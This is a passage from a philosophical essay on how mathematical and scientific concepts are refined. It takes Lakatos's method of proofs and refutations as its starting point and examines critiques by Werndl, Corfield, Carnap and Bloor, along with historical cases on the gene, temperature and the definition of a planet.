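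A new definition is redundancy-justified if it drops a condition from an accepted one because that condition follows from the rest. A Bernoulli system is mathematically equivalent to repeated independent rolls of a die, which may be biased and have any number of sides. The kneaded dough is equivalent to rolls of a fair two-sided die. For systems that change continuously, Donald Ornstein first required that observing the system at any regular interval, such as every second or every half-second, give a Bernoulli system. He then proved that if this holds for one interval, it holds for all of them, so the shorter definition mentions only one. Werndl notes that the longer version may still be better in a textbook, because it is easier to understand.

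Some of these notions have several equivalent definitions, which can have different grounds.

| Ground | Notions with a definition justified in this way |
|---|---|
| Idea about the natural world | Weak mixing, strong mixing, Kolmogorov mixing, Bernoulli systems, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |
| Stated condition | Weak mixing, Bernoulli systems |
| Removal of redundancy | Kolmogorov systems, Bernoulli systems in continuous time |
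| Proof of a conjecture | Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |

Lakatos's reason for preferring a definition thus applies to one of the six notions, and there is also another reason to prefer that one. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that two systems could pass a standard test for equivalence, which compares their spectra, without being equivalent. Tosses of a fair coin and rolls of a fair three-sided die pass this test. But equivalent systems have the same entropy, and the coin's is 1 bit while the die's is about 1.58 bits, so they are not equivalent. The proof needs entropy to be the highest figure over all choices of boxes, because the figure for any one choice depends on the boxes as well as the system.

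Werndl believes that most subjects with explicit definitions in twentieth-century and later mathematics contain some of the proof-generated, condition-justified and redundancy-justified kinds. She thinks nearly all subjects that aim partly to describe nature also contain natural-world-justified definitions. She bases this on her knowledge of mathematics and did not count cases outside ergodic theory. She does show that Lakatos could have found other grounds for definitions close to his own examples. One common definition of the families of sets used in measure theory requires that we can take complements, unions and intersections without leaving the family. Many textbooks leave out intersections because we can build them from complements and unions.

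Mistaking one ground for another can lead to errors. Ornstein also defined Bernoulli systems by requiring a choice of boxes for which the records are independent and together determine the system's state. Some philosophers have defended this as a direct description of randomness, pointing only to the independence. Werndl answers with a system that amounts to a stack of dough sheets, each kneaded separately. The left-right records are still independent, but the sheets never mix with one another, so the stack is not a Bernoulli system. The requirement that the records determine the state is there to make the definition equivalent to the one about dice.

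Werndl's argument is convincing against the view that only proofs can justify a definition. Lakatos may not have held that view, since he said in his thesis that his account did not cover all of mathematics. One of her examples is also closer to his method than she suggests. Hopf had another route to weak mixing, which began with a conjectured equivalence involving strong mixing. He could not prove the conjecture, and it later turned out to be false. He replaced strong mixing with a weaker property for which the equivalence held. That looks a lot like repairing a conjecture, although no counterexample guided him.

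Both accounts also lack a general explanation of which conjectures and conditions are valuable. This matters because a proof-generated definition is only as good as the conjecture it helps to prove, and a condition-justified definition is only as good as the condition. Werndl says that providing such an explanation would take further research.

### Corfield on where new concepts come from

Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, agrees with Lakatos that mathematicians can have good reasons for changing their concepts and problems. His main objection is that Lakatos treats proofs and refutations as the means of making these changes. He discusses an exchange in which the pupil Omega wants to find exactly which solids satisfy Euler's formula. The pupils call these solids Eulerian. Zeta replies that being Eulerian may be an accidental property that is not worth explaining. Corfield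 points out that the property did mark a class worth having, the polyhedra homeomorphic to a sphere, meaning that we can deform their surfaces into a sphere without tearing or gluing.

Satisfying the formula is equivalent to having no tunnels only for a single closed surface that does not touch itself and whose faces have no holes. The drilled cube satisfies the formula despite its tunnel, and so does a cube with a cavity shaped like a mitred picture frame, since its two surfaces contribute 2 and 0. So Zeta was partly right. The boundary Omega was looking for is irregular, but a much better one lies close to it.

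Cauchy's proof leads towards this class, but mathematicians had other reasons to care about it. In the 1850s Bernhard Riemann counted the cuts that one can make in a surface before it falls apart, because he needed the number to study functions of complex numbers. Enrico Betti later extended such counts to higher dimensions. Corfield complains that Lakatos jumps from the 1830s to Poincaré's work in the 1890s without mentioning Riemann or Betti, and thinks this omission led Lakatos to rely too heavily on his method. The complaint is fair, because Lakatos credits the definition of a tunnel by cuts to the work on Lhuilier's formula, when Riemann was already using such cuts for a different purpose.

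Corfield makes a similar argument about Poincaré in *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* (2003). According to Paseau's *What the foundationalist filter kept out*, Corfield holds that Poincaré developed algebraic topology to provide tools for other parts of mathematics, not to prove a specific conjecture.

Mathematicians also form concepts by analogy, which Corfield thinks they value more than the guessing from examples that Lakatos took from Pólya. William Hamilton wanted to do for three dimensions what complex numbers do for two, and ended up with the quaternions, which have four. Physicists later cut these down to three-dimensional vectors. Vectors can be multiplied in two ways, and in both, two non-zero vectors can have a product of zero, which never happens with complex numbers. Corfield says logic alone could not settle whether vectors were a proper end to Hamilton's search. Mathematicians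 had to argue about which features of the older number systems were worth keeping.

This kind of argument continues after a theory gets axioms, contrary to what Lakatos thought. Mathematicians who accept the same theorem still disagree about whether a definition has the right level of generality, or which of two generalisations is better. In his book Corfield suggests five signs of progress: a development may allow new calculations, connect existing fields, reorganise them, open up new ones, or lead to applications outside mathematics. He applies these to groupoids. A group, the usual way to describe symmetry, lets us combine any two operations, while a groupoid lets us combine two only if the second starts where the first ends, as with journeys between cities. Corfield thinks groupoids do well at reorganising fields and opening up new ones, but less well at calculation and applications.

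These signs begin to fill the gap that Werndl left. Paseau doubts that they are as independent of theorems as Corfield thinks. A new technique for solving equations yields many theorems about their solutions, and perhaps a reorganisation is valuable only because it leads to more general theorems. A defender of Lakatos could use this to argue that we do judge definitions by what they let us prove, provided we count all of it. But this claim is much weaker than Lakatos's, because it no longer traces a definition to the needs of a particular proof and would be true of almost any definition that mathematicians have kept.

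De Benedetto (2023), in *Lakatosian and Euclidean populations*, responds to the objections by treating Lakatos's pattern as one among several. He proposes that concepts follow it to different degrees, depending partly on how many rival versions there are and how strongly they compete. "Polyhedron", for example, had many rival definitions, whereas the positive integers, as Feferman pointed out, never did. De Benedetto's proposal seems the best way to keep what is right in Lakatos.

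### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a different way of improving concepts, called explication, which replaces an unclear concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). We first clarify the old concept by giving examples and saying which use of it we mean. We then judge the replacement by four criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out.

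- Exactness: the new concept belongs to a clear and precise system of language.
- Similarity: we can use it for many of the purposes that the old one served.
- Fruitfulness: it is useful in theories, for instance in stating laws.
- Simplicity: it is the simplest concept that does well enough on the other three.

Similarity can give way to the other criteria, as when biologists, with good reason, stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap also held that an explication is never simply correct, so several can coexist for different purposes. For example, when scientists say that evidence confirms a theory, they may mean that the theory is now probable or only that it is more probable than before. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 10% confirms it in the second sense but not in the first. Carnap kept both concepts and showed that an apparent proof that everything confirms everything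 else depended on confusing them.

Carnap's criteria explain how a definition can be good without coming from a proof, which Lakatos's account does not. "Convex polyhedron" is exact, simple, close to what early geometers had in mind and useful in many theorems, but Lakatos tends to treat it as a timid retreat. Delta's rule about planes that cut a polyhedron in a single polygon is exact but not fruitful, so the criteria also explain what is wrong with it.

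But Carnap does not tell us how to find a fruitful concept. We could clarify our ordinary idea of a solid for years without thinking of a surface that stretches flat when we remove a face. To think of that, we need Cauchy's proof and some solids on which it fails. Carnap also required the new concept to be more precise than the old one, which rules out some of Lakatos's best cases. Ordinary convergence and uniform convergence are equally precise. Mathematicians needed uniform convergence because ordinary convergence was too weak for their theorem.

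Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject, much as Pi accuses the class of doing. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when we speak more exactly. His reply works well for the question of whether a picture frame is really a polyhedron, but it doesn't help explain why V − E + F is 0 for the frame, because that question remains however we define "polyhedron".

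### Conceptual engineering

Conceptual engineering, a newer and broader term than explication, means deliberately assessing and improving concepts. Brun (2015) treats explication as the part of it that serves theoretical purposes. Other projects may serve practical or political purposes. Conceptual engineers can also ask whether we should keep a concept at all.

Tanswell (2017), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, argues that mathematical concepts, like other concepts, have open texture, so there is room to improve them even though they are supposed to be exact. The philosopher Herman Cappelen had claimed that there are no "safe spaces" for concepts, and Tanswell argues that mathematics is no exception. He draws on Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which their practice actually follows.

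Tanswell applies the distinction to the foundations of set theory, but it also works well for polyhedra. Legendre's stated definition, which includes the hollow cube, was his manifest concept, and the narrower one he reasoned with was his operative concept. Lakatos describes this mismatch in detail but has no general term for it, and Carnap's four criteria do not cover it. The mismatch matters because the two concepts require different repairs. Legendre could have rewritten his definition to fit his practice, as Delta did, or extended his practice to cover everything that fitted his definition, as Gamma wanted.

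Tanswell's main case is a dispute over what sets are. On the Universe view there is a single universe of sets, and on the Multiverse view there are many, all equally legitimate. The two views differ on questions that the standard axioms leave open, such as whether any infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. On the first view there is one right answer, even if nobody ever finds it, while on the second the answer is yes in some universes and no in others. Tanswell thinks conceptual engineering can help make progress on the dispute, and it at least lets us ask what mathematicians need a concept of set to do. Lakatos's method gives little help here, because neither side is defending a theorem against a counterexample and there is no failed proof to search for a missing condition.

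## Refining concepts in the empirical sciences

Chemists can explain why metals conduct electricity, though they cannot prove that all metals do so in the way that Cauchy tried to prove Euler's formula. An explanation, like a proof, depends on assumptions that may fail in some cases. Motterlini draws this comparison in *Professor Lakatos Between the Hegelian Devil and the Popperian Deep Blue Sea*. A physicist whose prediction fails has to consider the whole experimental set-up to guess what went wrong, just as a mathematician who meets a counterexample has to search the proof for a hidden assumption. If the comparison holds, scientists can improve their concepts much as the Teacher's class did.

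Lakatos was interested in scientific concepts long before he wrote about polyhedra. In 1947 he received a doctorate from Debrecen University for a thesis called "On the Sociology of Concept Formation in the Natural Sciences". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Marxist philosopher György Lukács, notorious for his disdain for inconvenient facts, strongly influenced it. The title suggests that Lakatos was looking for social explanations of concepts, as Kenneth Caneva later did in a study of electromagnetism. But in 1956 Lakatos told an audience in Budapest that students must learn to respect facts, and in *Proofs and Refutations* he explains changes in concepts mainly by the arguments people give for them.

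### The argument

We can set out the case for carrying the method over to science in five steps.

1. Scientists accept a generalisation, that all As are B, and have an explanation of why it holds.
2. They find an anomaly, an A that does not seem to be B.
3. The explanation implies that every A is B if certain assumptions hold, so at least one of them must fail for the anomaly.
4. The scientists find out which one.
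5. The cases for which that assumption holds have enough in common to deserve a concept of their own.

The conclusion is that scientists can reach a better concept by tracing an anomaly to an assumption. The third step follows logically if the observation is correct. The second, fourth and fifth need defending, and all three are easier to defend in geometry. Anyone can count the edges of a picture frame and find the step at which Cauchy's proof fails for it. Any exact condition also defines a class of solids, though the class may be uninteresting.

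The second step assumes that scientists notice the anomaly before they have a new theory. Lightman and Gingerich, in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, argue that scientists sometimes notice it only afterwards, and until then ignore the odd fact or take it for granted. One of their examples, as summarised by MIT News, is the resemblance between continents on opposite sides of an ocean. Geologists believed that land could move only up and down, so most of them thought the resemblance was accidental. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, but his theory remained controversial until the 1960s, when plate tectonics explained how they could move. So the steps are in the wrong order for most geologists, though not for Wegener, who saw an anomaly from the start.

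Examples of successful science cannot establish the argument by themselves, because a philosopher can choose examples that support it. Joseph Pitt has raised this objection to historical case studies in general. Burian (2022), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, replies that good case studies can reveal kinds of scientific reasoning that the standard philosophical accounts leave out. The examples of the gene, temperature and the planet cannot show how often scientists follow Lakatos's method, but they help us see where the five steps go wrong.

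### The gene

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists took them up in 1900. Many early geneticists spoke of "unit-characters", as if each hereditary unit corresponded to one visible trait. They explained Mendel's results by assuming that an organism has two factors for a trait and passes on one at random. If each parent has one dominant factor A and one recessive factor a, a quarter of their offspring should be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so three quarters should show the dominant trait.

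Yellow mice did not fit the expected 3 to 1 ratio. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that he could not breed a pure yellow strain, because every yellow mouse also carried a factor for another colour. In 1910 William Castle and Clarence Little reported that matings between yellow mice had produced 800 yellow young and 435 of other colours. These counts were closer to a ratio of 2 to 1, which would have given about 823 and 412, than to 3 to 1, which would have given about 926 and 309.

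Biologists blamed three different assumptions.

- Thomas Hunt Morgan doubted that the two factors separate cleanly when an animal forms eggs or sperm.
- Cuénot thought that eggs with the yellow factor rejected sperm that also had it.
- Castle and Little thought that embryos with two yellow factors formed but died.

Counting the offspring helps to decide between the last two accounts. If eggs with the A allele were fertilized only by sperm with the a allele, they would all become Aa. Half of the remaining eggs would also become Aa, so the ratio of Aa to aa would still be 3 to 1. If instead the AA embryos die, there should be two Aa for every aa, and litters should be smaller. Castle and Little's numbers fit the second account much better, and in 1917 researchers who dissected pregnant mice found the dying embryos.

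The philosopher Lindley Darden has used Lakatos's terms monster-barring and exception-barring to describe how geneticists dealt with anomalies. She also distinguishes three kinds of anomaly, as Millstein explains in a review of *Reasoning in Biological Discoveries*, a 2006 collection of Darden's essays. A monster anomaly is abnormal, and a special-case anomaly is normal but limited in scope. A model anomaly is both normal and typical, so it can serve as a pattern for revising the theory.

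In these terms the yellow mice are a monster anomaly. Geneticists kept Mendel's explanation and said that something had gone wrong later, as the embryo developed. Their excuse implied that there were dead embryos to find, whereas the new definitions Delta used to exclude the hollow cube gave nobody anything to look for. An empirical scientist who bars a monster can therefore sometimes test whether it was right to do so.

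Sweet peas turned out to be a model anomaly. Mendel had also found that the factors for different traits pass to offspring independently, but from 1905 William Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett reported crosses that broke this rule. Purple flowers are dominant over red, and long pollen grains over round ones. When the three bred from hybrids with both pairs of factors, the combinations of traits found in the hybrids' parents appeared far more often than independent inheritance would predict.

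| Flowers and pollen | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Purple, long | 3,911 | 4,831 |
| Purple, round | 1,303 | 390 |
| Red, long | 1,303 | 393 |
| Red, round | 435 | 1,338 |

A red plant with round pollen must inherit both recessive factors from each side. Such plants made up about 19% of the total, and the square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, so about 44% of the hybrids' reproductive cells must have carried both recessive factors. If the factors were inherited independently, the figure would have been 25%.

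Exception-barring would have meant listing the pairs of traits that break the rule and keeping it for the rest, but geneticists wanted an explanation. Bateson suggested that cells with the original combinations multiply faster, giving the proportions 7 : 1 : 1 : 7. Each original combination then makes up 7/16 of the cells, or about 44%, which matches the sweet pea results. In 1911 Morgan proposed another explanation that fits these results, in which factors lie along the chromosomes, threadlike bodies in the cell, and neighbouring factors tend to stay together when chromosomes exchange pieces.

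Alfred Sturtevant, Morgan's student, found better evidence in 1913. If factors lie in a line, the rates at which they separate should roughly add up, like distances along a road. In fruit flies, the factors for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in 29.7% of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0%. White eyes and miniature wings should therefore separate in about 32.7%, and Sturtevant observed 33.7%. Bateson's theory gave no obvious reason to expect the rates to add up.

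The concept of a hereditary unit changed along with the explanations.

| Date | Hereditary unit |
|---|---|
| About 1900 | A unit-character, matched to one visible trait |
| 1909 | Wilhelm Johannsen's "gene", which is whatever in the reproductive cells helps to determine traits, with no claim about what it is made of |
| By 1915 | For Morgan's group, something with a fixed place on a chromosome, which may affect several traits |
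| 1957 | For Seymour Benzer, three separate units: of function, of mutation and of recombination |

Morgan's group could define genes by their positions without knowing what genes were. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* notes, nobody yet knew how genes reproduced, mutated or produced their effects. Geneticists had assumed that the unit that produces an effect is also the smallest unit that can mutate and the smallest that recombination can separate. Benzer used a virus to map many mutations inside a single unit of function, which showed that the units of function, mutation and recombination were not the same. This closely resembles finding a hidden lemma, because no one had thought to state the assumption until it failed.

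The gene is a good case for the method, but Morgan got chromosomes from microscopists, who had been studying them since the nineteenth century for other reasons, and not from analysing Mendel's explanation. Darden and Nancy Maull call a theory that connects two fields in this way an interfield theory, and Lakatos's account does not accommodate such theories. Corfield made a similar complaint about topology, where an important concept came from Riemann's work on another problem.

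Millstein has doubts about Darden's categories. Many philosophers question whether biologists can call anything "normal", and scientists may call an anomaly abnormal just to dismiss it. There is also no sharp line between rare and typical cases, which makes it hard to settle how important an anomaly is. These are good objections to the labels, but they weaken the explanation of the yellow mice less, because it does not depend on calling the mice abnormal. It requires only that the factors separated as usual and that the embryos died later, and biologists could check both.

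The dispute over bacterial mutation was harder to settle. Biologists had held that mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported bacterial mutations that seemed to be exceptions. *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution in the Case of Adaptive Mutation* (Darden 2006) recounts that people first called these mutations "directed" and later "adaptive". Millstein explains that the controversy shifted to whether stress increases mutations in general, some of which happen to help. That weaker claim does not require bacteria to produce useful mutations in particular, so the change of name removed much of the conflict with the old generalisation.

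### Finding the faulty assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory usually makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, we know that something in the combination is false, but not what. A proof has the same problem in principle, since any of its lemmas may be at fault. But the Teacher can take a particular solid through Cauchy's proof and see which step fails, whereas a scientist may need a new experiment to test each assumption, and that experiment will have assumptions of its own.

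Darden and Cook describe such a search in a genetics laboratory at Rockefeller University, where Darden spent five months in 1994. The researchers suspected that genes are more easily damaged while a cell is copying them into RNA, because the two strands of DNA then separate. They used bacteria with a defective gene for digesting lactose. They gave some of the bacteria a chemical that makes the cell start copying this gene, and exposed all of them to a substance that causes mutations. They then counted the colonies that could live on lactose, because a mutation must have restored the gene in those colonies. They expected more of them when the gene was being copied, but found no difference in this experiment. A different procedure gave 1.6 times as many, but they could not increase the effect.

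Instead of rejecting their hypothesis, the researchers first asked whether the experiment was a fair test. They wrote out the process in more detail and looked for everything that could go wrong at each step. For example, the cells might repair the damage before anyone could detect it. Darden says that this brought out unstated assumptions, and that she sometimes nudged the group to state them. The pupils do much the same with the cylinder, but they find the step that fails, whereas the geneticists had a list of possible failures and still no confirmed prediction.

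### Temperature

The observation itself may also be wrong. Elliott (2004), in *Error as Means to Discovery*, describes the early stages of discovery as probing for errors. The paper's example is chemical hormesis, in which toxic chemicals have anomalous effects at low doses. A toxicologist who sees such an effect has good reason to look for a mistake in the experiment before rethinking what makes a chemical toxic.

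*Inventing Temperature* (Hasok Chang, 2004) describes how scientists had to improve the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it together. A simple thermometer relies on the assumption that its liquid expands evenly as it warms. To test this, we would have to compare the expansion with the true temperature, which we cannot know without a thermometer we already trust. The choice of liquid greatly affects the readings. If we fill a glass thermometer with water and mark the freezing and boiling points as 0 and 100, it will read only about 26 when a modern thermometer reads 50. Just above freezing, its reading will even fall as the water warms, because water contracts until it reaches 4 °C.

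The boiling point was also less reliable than it seemed. In the eighteenth century, many people thought that pure water always boils at the same temperature at a given air pressure. Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, and he wanted to know the temperature of "true" boiling without it. He spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The water then reached about 112 °C before boiling explosively.

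The old generalisation had depended on a hidden assumption that steam bubbles can form easily. They usually start from dissolved air or a rough surface, and De Luc had removed most of the air. So far this is what Lakatos would expect, but De Luc's purer concept of boiling was useless as a standard. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish found a better thing to measure without needing a better definition of boiling: it recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the temperature was steadier.

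In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that any of them was right, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees near 350 °C, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. Their agreement does not prove that air expands evenly, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

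William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular substance. He proposed one in 1848 and replaced it in 1854 with the one that physicists adopted. Imagine a perfectly efficient engine that takes in heat Q₁ at a temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. Thomson's definition is

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 joules of heat and gives out 300 joules of heat, the higher temperature is 4/3 of the lower one. Before Thomson, a temperature was in practice a number read from the expansion of some fluid between two fixed points. His definition meant that such a reading could be wrong. Nobody can build the perfect engine, so Thomson and James Joule used experiments on real gases to work out how much gas thermometer readings needed correcting.

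Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard and use it to make a better one, which then corrects the first. We originally trusted thermometers because they mostly agreed with our sense of hot and cold. Now, if a room feels warm to one person and cold to another, we believe the thermometer.

Chang's account seems right, and it covers something that Lakatos's leaves out. The closest case in the dialogue is the argument over the star polyhedron, where the count depends on what we mean by a face, but no pupil has to use a bad count to construct a better one. Another difference is that Thomson's definition came from a condition he wanted a temperature scale to meet, not from a counterexample. This makes his work closer to what Werndl calls condition-justification.

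### The planet

The ancient Greeks used the word "planet" for any light that wandered among the fixed stars, so they counted the Sun and the Moon as planets. After Copernicus, astronomers came to use the word for bodies that circle the Sun, which included the Earth but excluded the Sun. They accepted Ceres as a planet in 1801, then found many similar bodies in the same region and began to list them separately as asteroids. Pluto, which Clyde Tombaugh discovered in 1930, had a similar history. From 1992 astronomers found more and more icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 they announced Eris, which has about a quarter more mass than Pluto, so it was hard to call Pluto a planet without also calling Eris one.

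There was no official definition to consult. In August 2006 a committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed counting any body that orbits a star and is massive enough for gravity to make it round, provided that it is not itself a star or a moon. This would have given twelve planets, including Ceres, Eris and Pluto's companion Charon. Many members objected, and about a week later some 400 of them voted on a different definition. A planet in the solar system now had to

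- orbit the Sun,
- have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a "dwarf planet", which under these rules is not a kind of planet.

The exclusion of Pluto only partly resembles monster-barring. Monster-barring begins with a counterexample to a conjecture, and Pluto did not refute any law about planets. Astronomers had to decide how to use a word, and some of them clearly disliked the prospect of dozens of planets. But there is also a physical reason for requiring a planet to clear its orbit. Large bodies sweep up or scatter the smaller ones near their orbits, and small bodies cannot. In 2006 Steven Soter suggested measuring this difference by dividing a body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone.

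| Body | Soter's ratio |
|---|---|
| Earth | 1,700,000 |
| Neptune | 24,000 |
| Ceres | 0.33 |
| Pluto | 0.077 |

Neptune has the lowest figure of the eight planets, but its figure is still more than 70,000 times that of Ceres. This gap does not depend on what we call the bodies on either side of it.

Critics soon pointed out that asteroids share Jupiter's orbit and that Pluto crosses Neptune's, so if "cleared" means completely empty, neither Jupiter nor Neptune is a planet. Soter's ratio resolves this problem, but the official definition does not include it or any other number. More seriously, the definition covers only bodies orbiting the Sun, and astronomers now know of thousands of planets around other stars. In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot and colleagues proposed replacing the definition with one based on mass limits, which would apply around any star. Their lower limit is 10²³ kilograms, about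 a third of Mercury's mass and nearly eight times Pluto's.

Other critics think planets should not be defined by their orbits. Kirby Runyon and colleagues proposed in 2017 to count as a planet every body that is round because of its own gravity and has never been a star. This would give more than a hundred planets, including our Moon. The class would be useful to geologists because round bodies are the ones likely to have layered interiors and complex surfaces. In 2019 Philip Metzger and colleagues challenged the usual history, finding that scientists went on calling asteroids planets well into the twentieth century and stopped mainly because they had learned more about what asteroids were like, rather than because asteroids share their orbits.

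Both classes are useful. An astronomer explaining how a solar system is arranged needs to know which bodies dominate their orbits, while a geologist studying Pluto's glaciers can ignore the question. The union could reasonably choose one meaning for its own catalogues, but a vote could not make that meaning the better one for every science.

The fifth step of the argument, that the repaired class deserves a concept, therefore depends on facts about the world as well as on convenience. Mathematicians can prove theorems about any class they define consistently, but in nature the cases that meet a condition may have little else in common, or several classes may overlap where we expected one, as happened with the gene. Researchers looking for the basic units inside neural networks face the same uncertainty.

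### Research programmes

Lakatos's later philosophy of science deals mainly with the difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. He argued that we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. The theories share a hard core of central claims, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A protective belt of other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how heavy they are, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the hard core and change the belt.

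Lakatos distinguished this from mere stubbornness by adding that a programme is progressive only if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also turned slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers again supposed that an unknown planet was responsible and named it Vulcan, but it did not exist. They reasoned the same way both times and could tell which repair was good only by searching for the planet.

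The same test separates the explanation of the yellow mice, which correctly predicted dead embryos, from Delta's definitions. It also allows for imperfect observations. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but the shift is so small that astronomers could not detect it until 1838. They were right not to give up the theory before then. Research programmes are much less useful for deciding which classes nature contains. A successful prediction is evidence for a theory that uses a concept, but "planet" can be defined in two different ways without either definition leading to a false prediction.

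Lakatos's methodology of scientific research programmes partly continues his earlier method of proofs and refutations. Motterlini describes both as directing refutations at auxiliary lemmas or assumptions to save a "hard core", but this description fits research programmes better than the dialogue. A Newtonian who changes an auxiliary assumption leaves the law of gravitation unchanged. When the class in the dialogue incorporates a lemma, it changes the conjecture itself, from all polyhedra to simple ones, and no claim has permanent protection.

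The two accounts also differ on whether counterexamples can be ignored. Lakatos criticised Cauchy and Abel for not returning to a theorem's proof despite exceptions to it. But he thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades without explaining Mercury's orbit. We can partly reconcile these judgements, because mathematicians could look for the mistake in Cauchy's argument, whereas astronomers had no comparable way to find the false assumption, so it was reasonable for them to wait.

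Some of the conflict remains, because the fault may lie in the hard core. It did in the case of Mercury's orbit, so a rule that directs scientists to the protective belt would have them look in the wrong place. The earlier method would have led them to consider that Newton's law might be wrong, but that alone would not have been enough. In 1894 Asaph Hall tried changing the law so that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This fitted Mercury's orbit but soon proved inconsistent with the Moon's. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which he had developed largely for other reasons.

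Darden, in *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution*, concludes that nobody has found a successful general model of scientific change, and counts Lakatos's research programmes among the attempts. She proposes looking instead for problem-solving strategies that give plausible results but can fail. The method of proofs and refutations works well as one of these. Scientists using it write out the explanation and ask which assumption the anomaly violates, which was a good approach in the cases of the yellow mice and the boiling water. It would not have led Morgan to look at chromosomes or Thomson to think about engines.

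## Whether reasons or social conditions decide the response

Lakatos's pupils give arguments for what they do, and the dialogue offers no other explanation of why Delta bars monsters while Rho adjusts them. The sociologist David Bloor thought this explanation was incomplete, and argued in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978) that the way a community treats counterexamples reflects how it is organised. If he is right, mathematicians may have adopted the Teacher's method because of how universities appointed professors, whatever the method's merits.

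Bloor starts from concept-stretching, arguing that if people can always widen a term, the possible counterexamples are endless and someone has to decide which ones to recognise. He compares this to conferring a knighthood, which makes a man a knight rather than revealing that he already was one. Because logic leaves these decisions open, Bloor concludes that people settle them by social negotiation, and that mathematics is the outcome of that negotiation "and nothing more".

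Bloor's argument works for some questions but not others. Social pressure could help decide whether a picture frame counts as a polyhedron, but it doesn't decide that the frame's V − E + F is 0. He also moves too quickly from "logic does not decide" to "society decides", since a mathematician may choose a definition because it gives a better theorem.

### Grid and group

Bloor took his explanation from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who studied how societies treat things that fall between their categories. Douglas argued that Leviticus forbids pork because the pig has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, so it straddles a boundary in the book's classification of animals. Bloor saw the same reaction in Delta's outburst against the hollow cube.

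Douglas compares societies along two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is the strength of the boundary between members and outsiders. It is high where the same people work together, marry one another and live in the same neighbourhood, and lower where someone under pressure can change jobs or friends. Grid is the strength of the divisions inside the society, such as ranks with their own rights and duties. It is high in an army and low in open competition. Bloor assigns each combination of group and grid its own response to counterexamples.

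| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Theorem and counterexample simply coexist | Monster-adjustment and exception-barring |
| Low grid | The method of proofs and refutations | Monster-barring |

Small, closed communities with few ranks tend to quarrel and to fear traitors. Suppose the leader of such a group owes his authority to a theorem. A rival can use a counterexample to unseat him, and neither side can risk a compromise, so the leader's supporters call the counterexample a monster.

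In a large system of stable institutions, nobody has the power to make others reject either the theorem or the counterexample, so people find ways to keep both. Bloor thinks this is why Euler's formula gained a term for each kind of exception. His account can explain at most why mathematicians wanted to add terms. It can't explain what the terms had to be, because each tunnel through a polyhedron lowers the number of vertices minus edges plus faces by 2, whatever the institutions are like.

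Where people compete as individuals, nobody can expect a lasting victory, and the rewards go to those who find something new. Competitors therefore have a motive to treat a counterexample as an opportunity. Bloor warns against thinking of them as free from social pressure, because competition is also a social pressure.

### The Prussian universities

Lakatos dated the method of proofs and refutations to Seidel's work in the 1840s, and explained why it came so late by saying that earlier mathematicians had been committed to the wrong methodology. Bloor calls this explanation weak, and he has a point, since it amounts to saying that mathematicians did not use the method because they were using other methods.

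Bloor bases his alternative on the historian R. Steven Turner's studies of Prussian universities. In the eighteenth century most German universities were closed corporations that chose their own professors, and they were full of feuds and accusations of corruption. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reforming ministries took control of appointments. The officials could not judge who would make a good colleague, so they read the candidates' publications and consulted specialists across Europe. They wanted excellence and a sense of the unity of knowledge, but they created competition, because anyone who hoped for a chair now had to make discoveries. In Douglas's terms, the universities began with low grid and high group, the reformers aimed for high grid and high group, and by 1840 both were low. According to Bloor's table, mathematicians should take up the new method under those conditions.

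The dates fit Bloor's explanation well, but he admits that Seidel worked in Munich, which was in Bavaria. He could have added that Seidel had studied at the Prussian universities of Berlin and Königsberg. The other two men who arrived at uniform convergence in the 1840s are harder to fit to the explanation. Weierstrass wrote his 1841 manuscript when he was starting out as a schoolteacher, and Stokes was a fellow of a Cambridge college, a corporation that chose its own members. Bloor could reply that he is explaining the method, not the concept, and that neither man reached the concept by looking for the flaw in Cauchy's proof, but that would leave Seidel as his only evidence for the revolution of the 1840s.

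Bloor offers Turner's work only as an example of a type of explanation and says that a study of France might give a different picture. He also expects that mathematicians used the method in earlier competitive periods and that it became less common again in some places after 1847. These are good predictions because a historian could check them, but he gives no example of either.

### Individuals who do not fit

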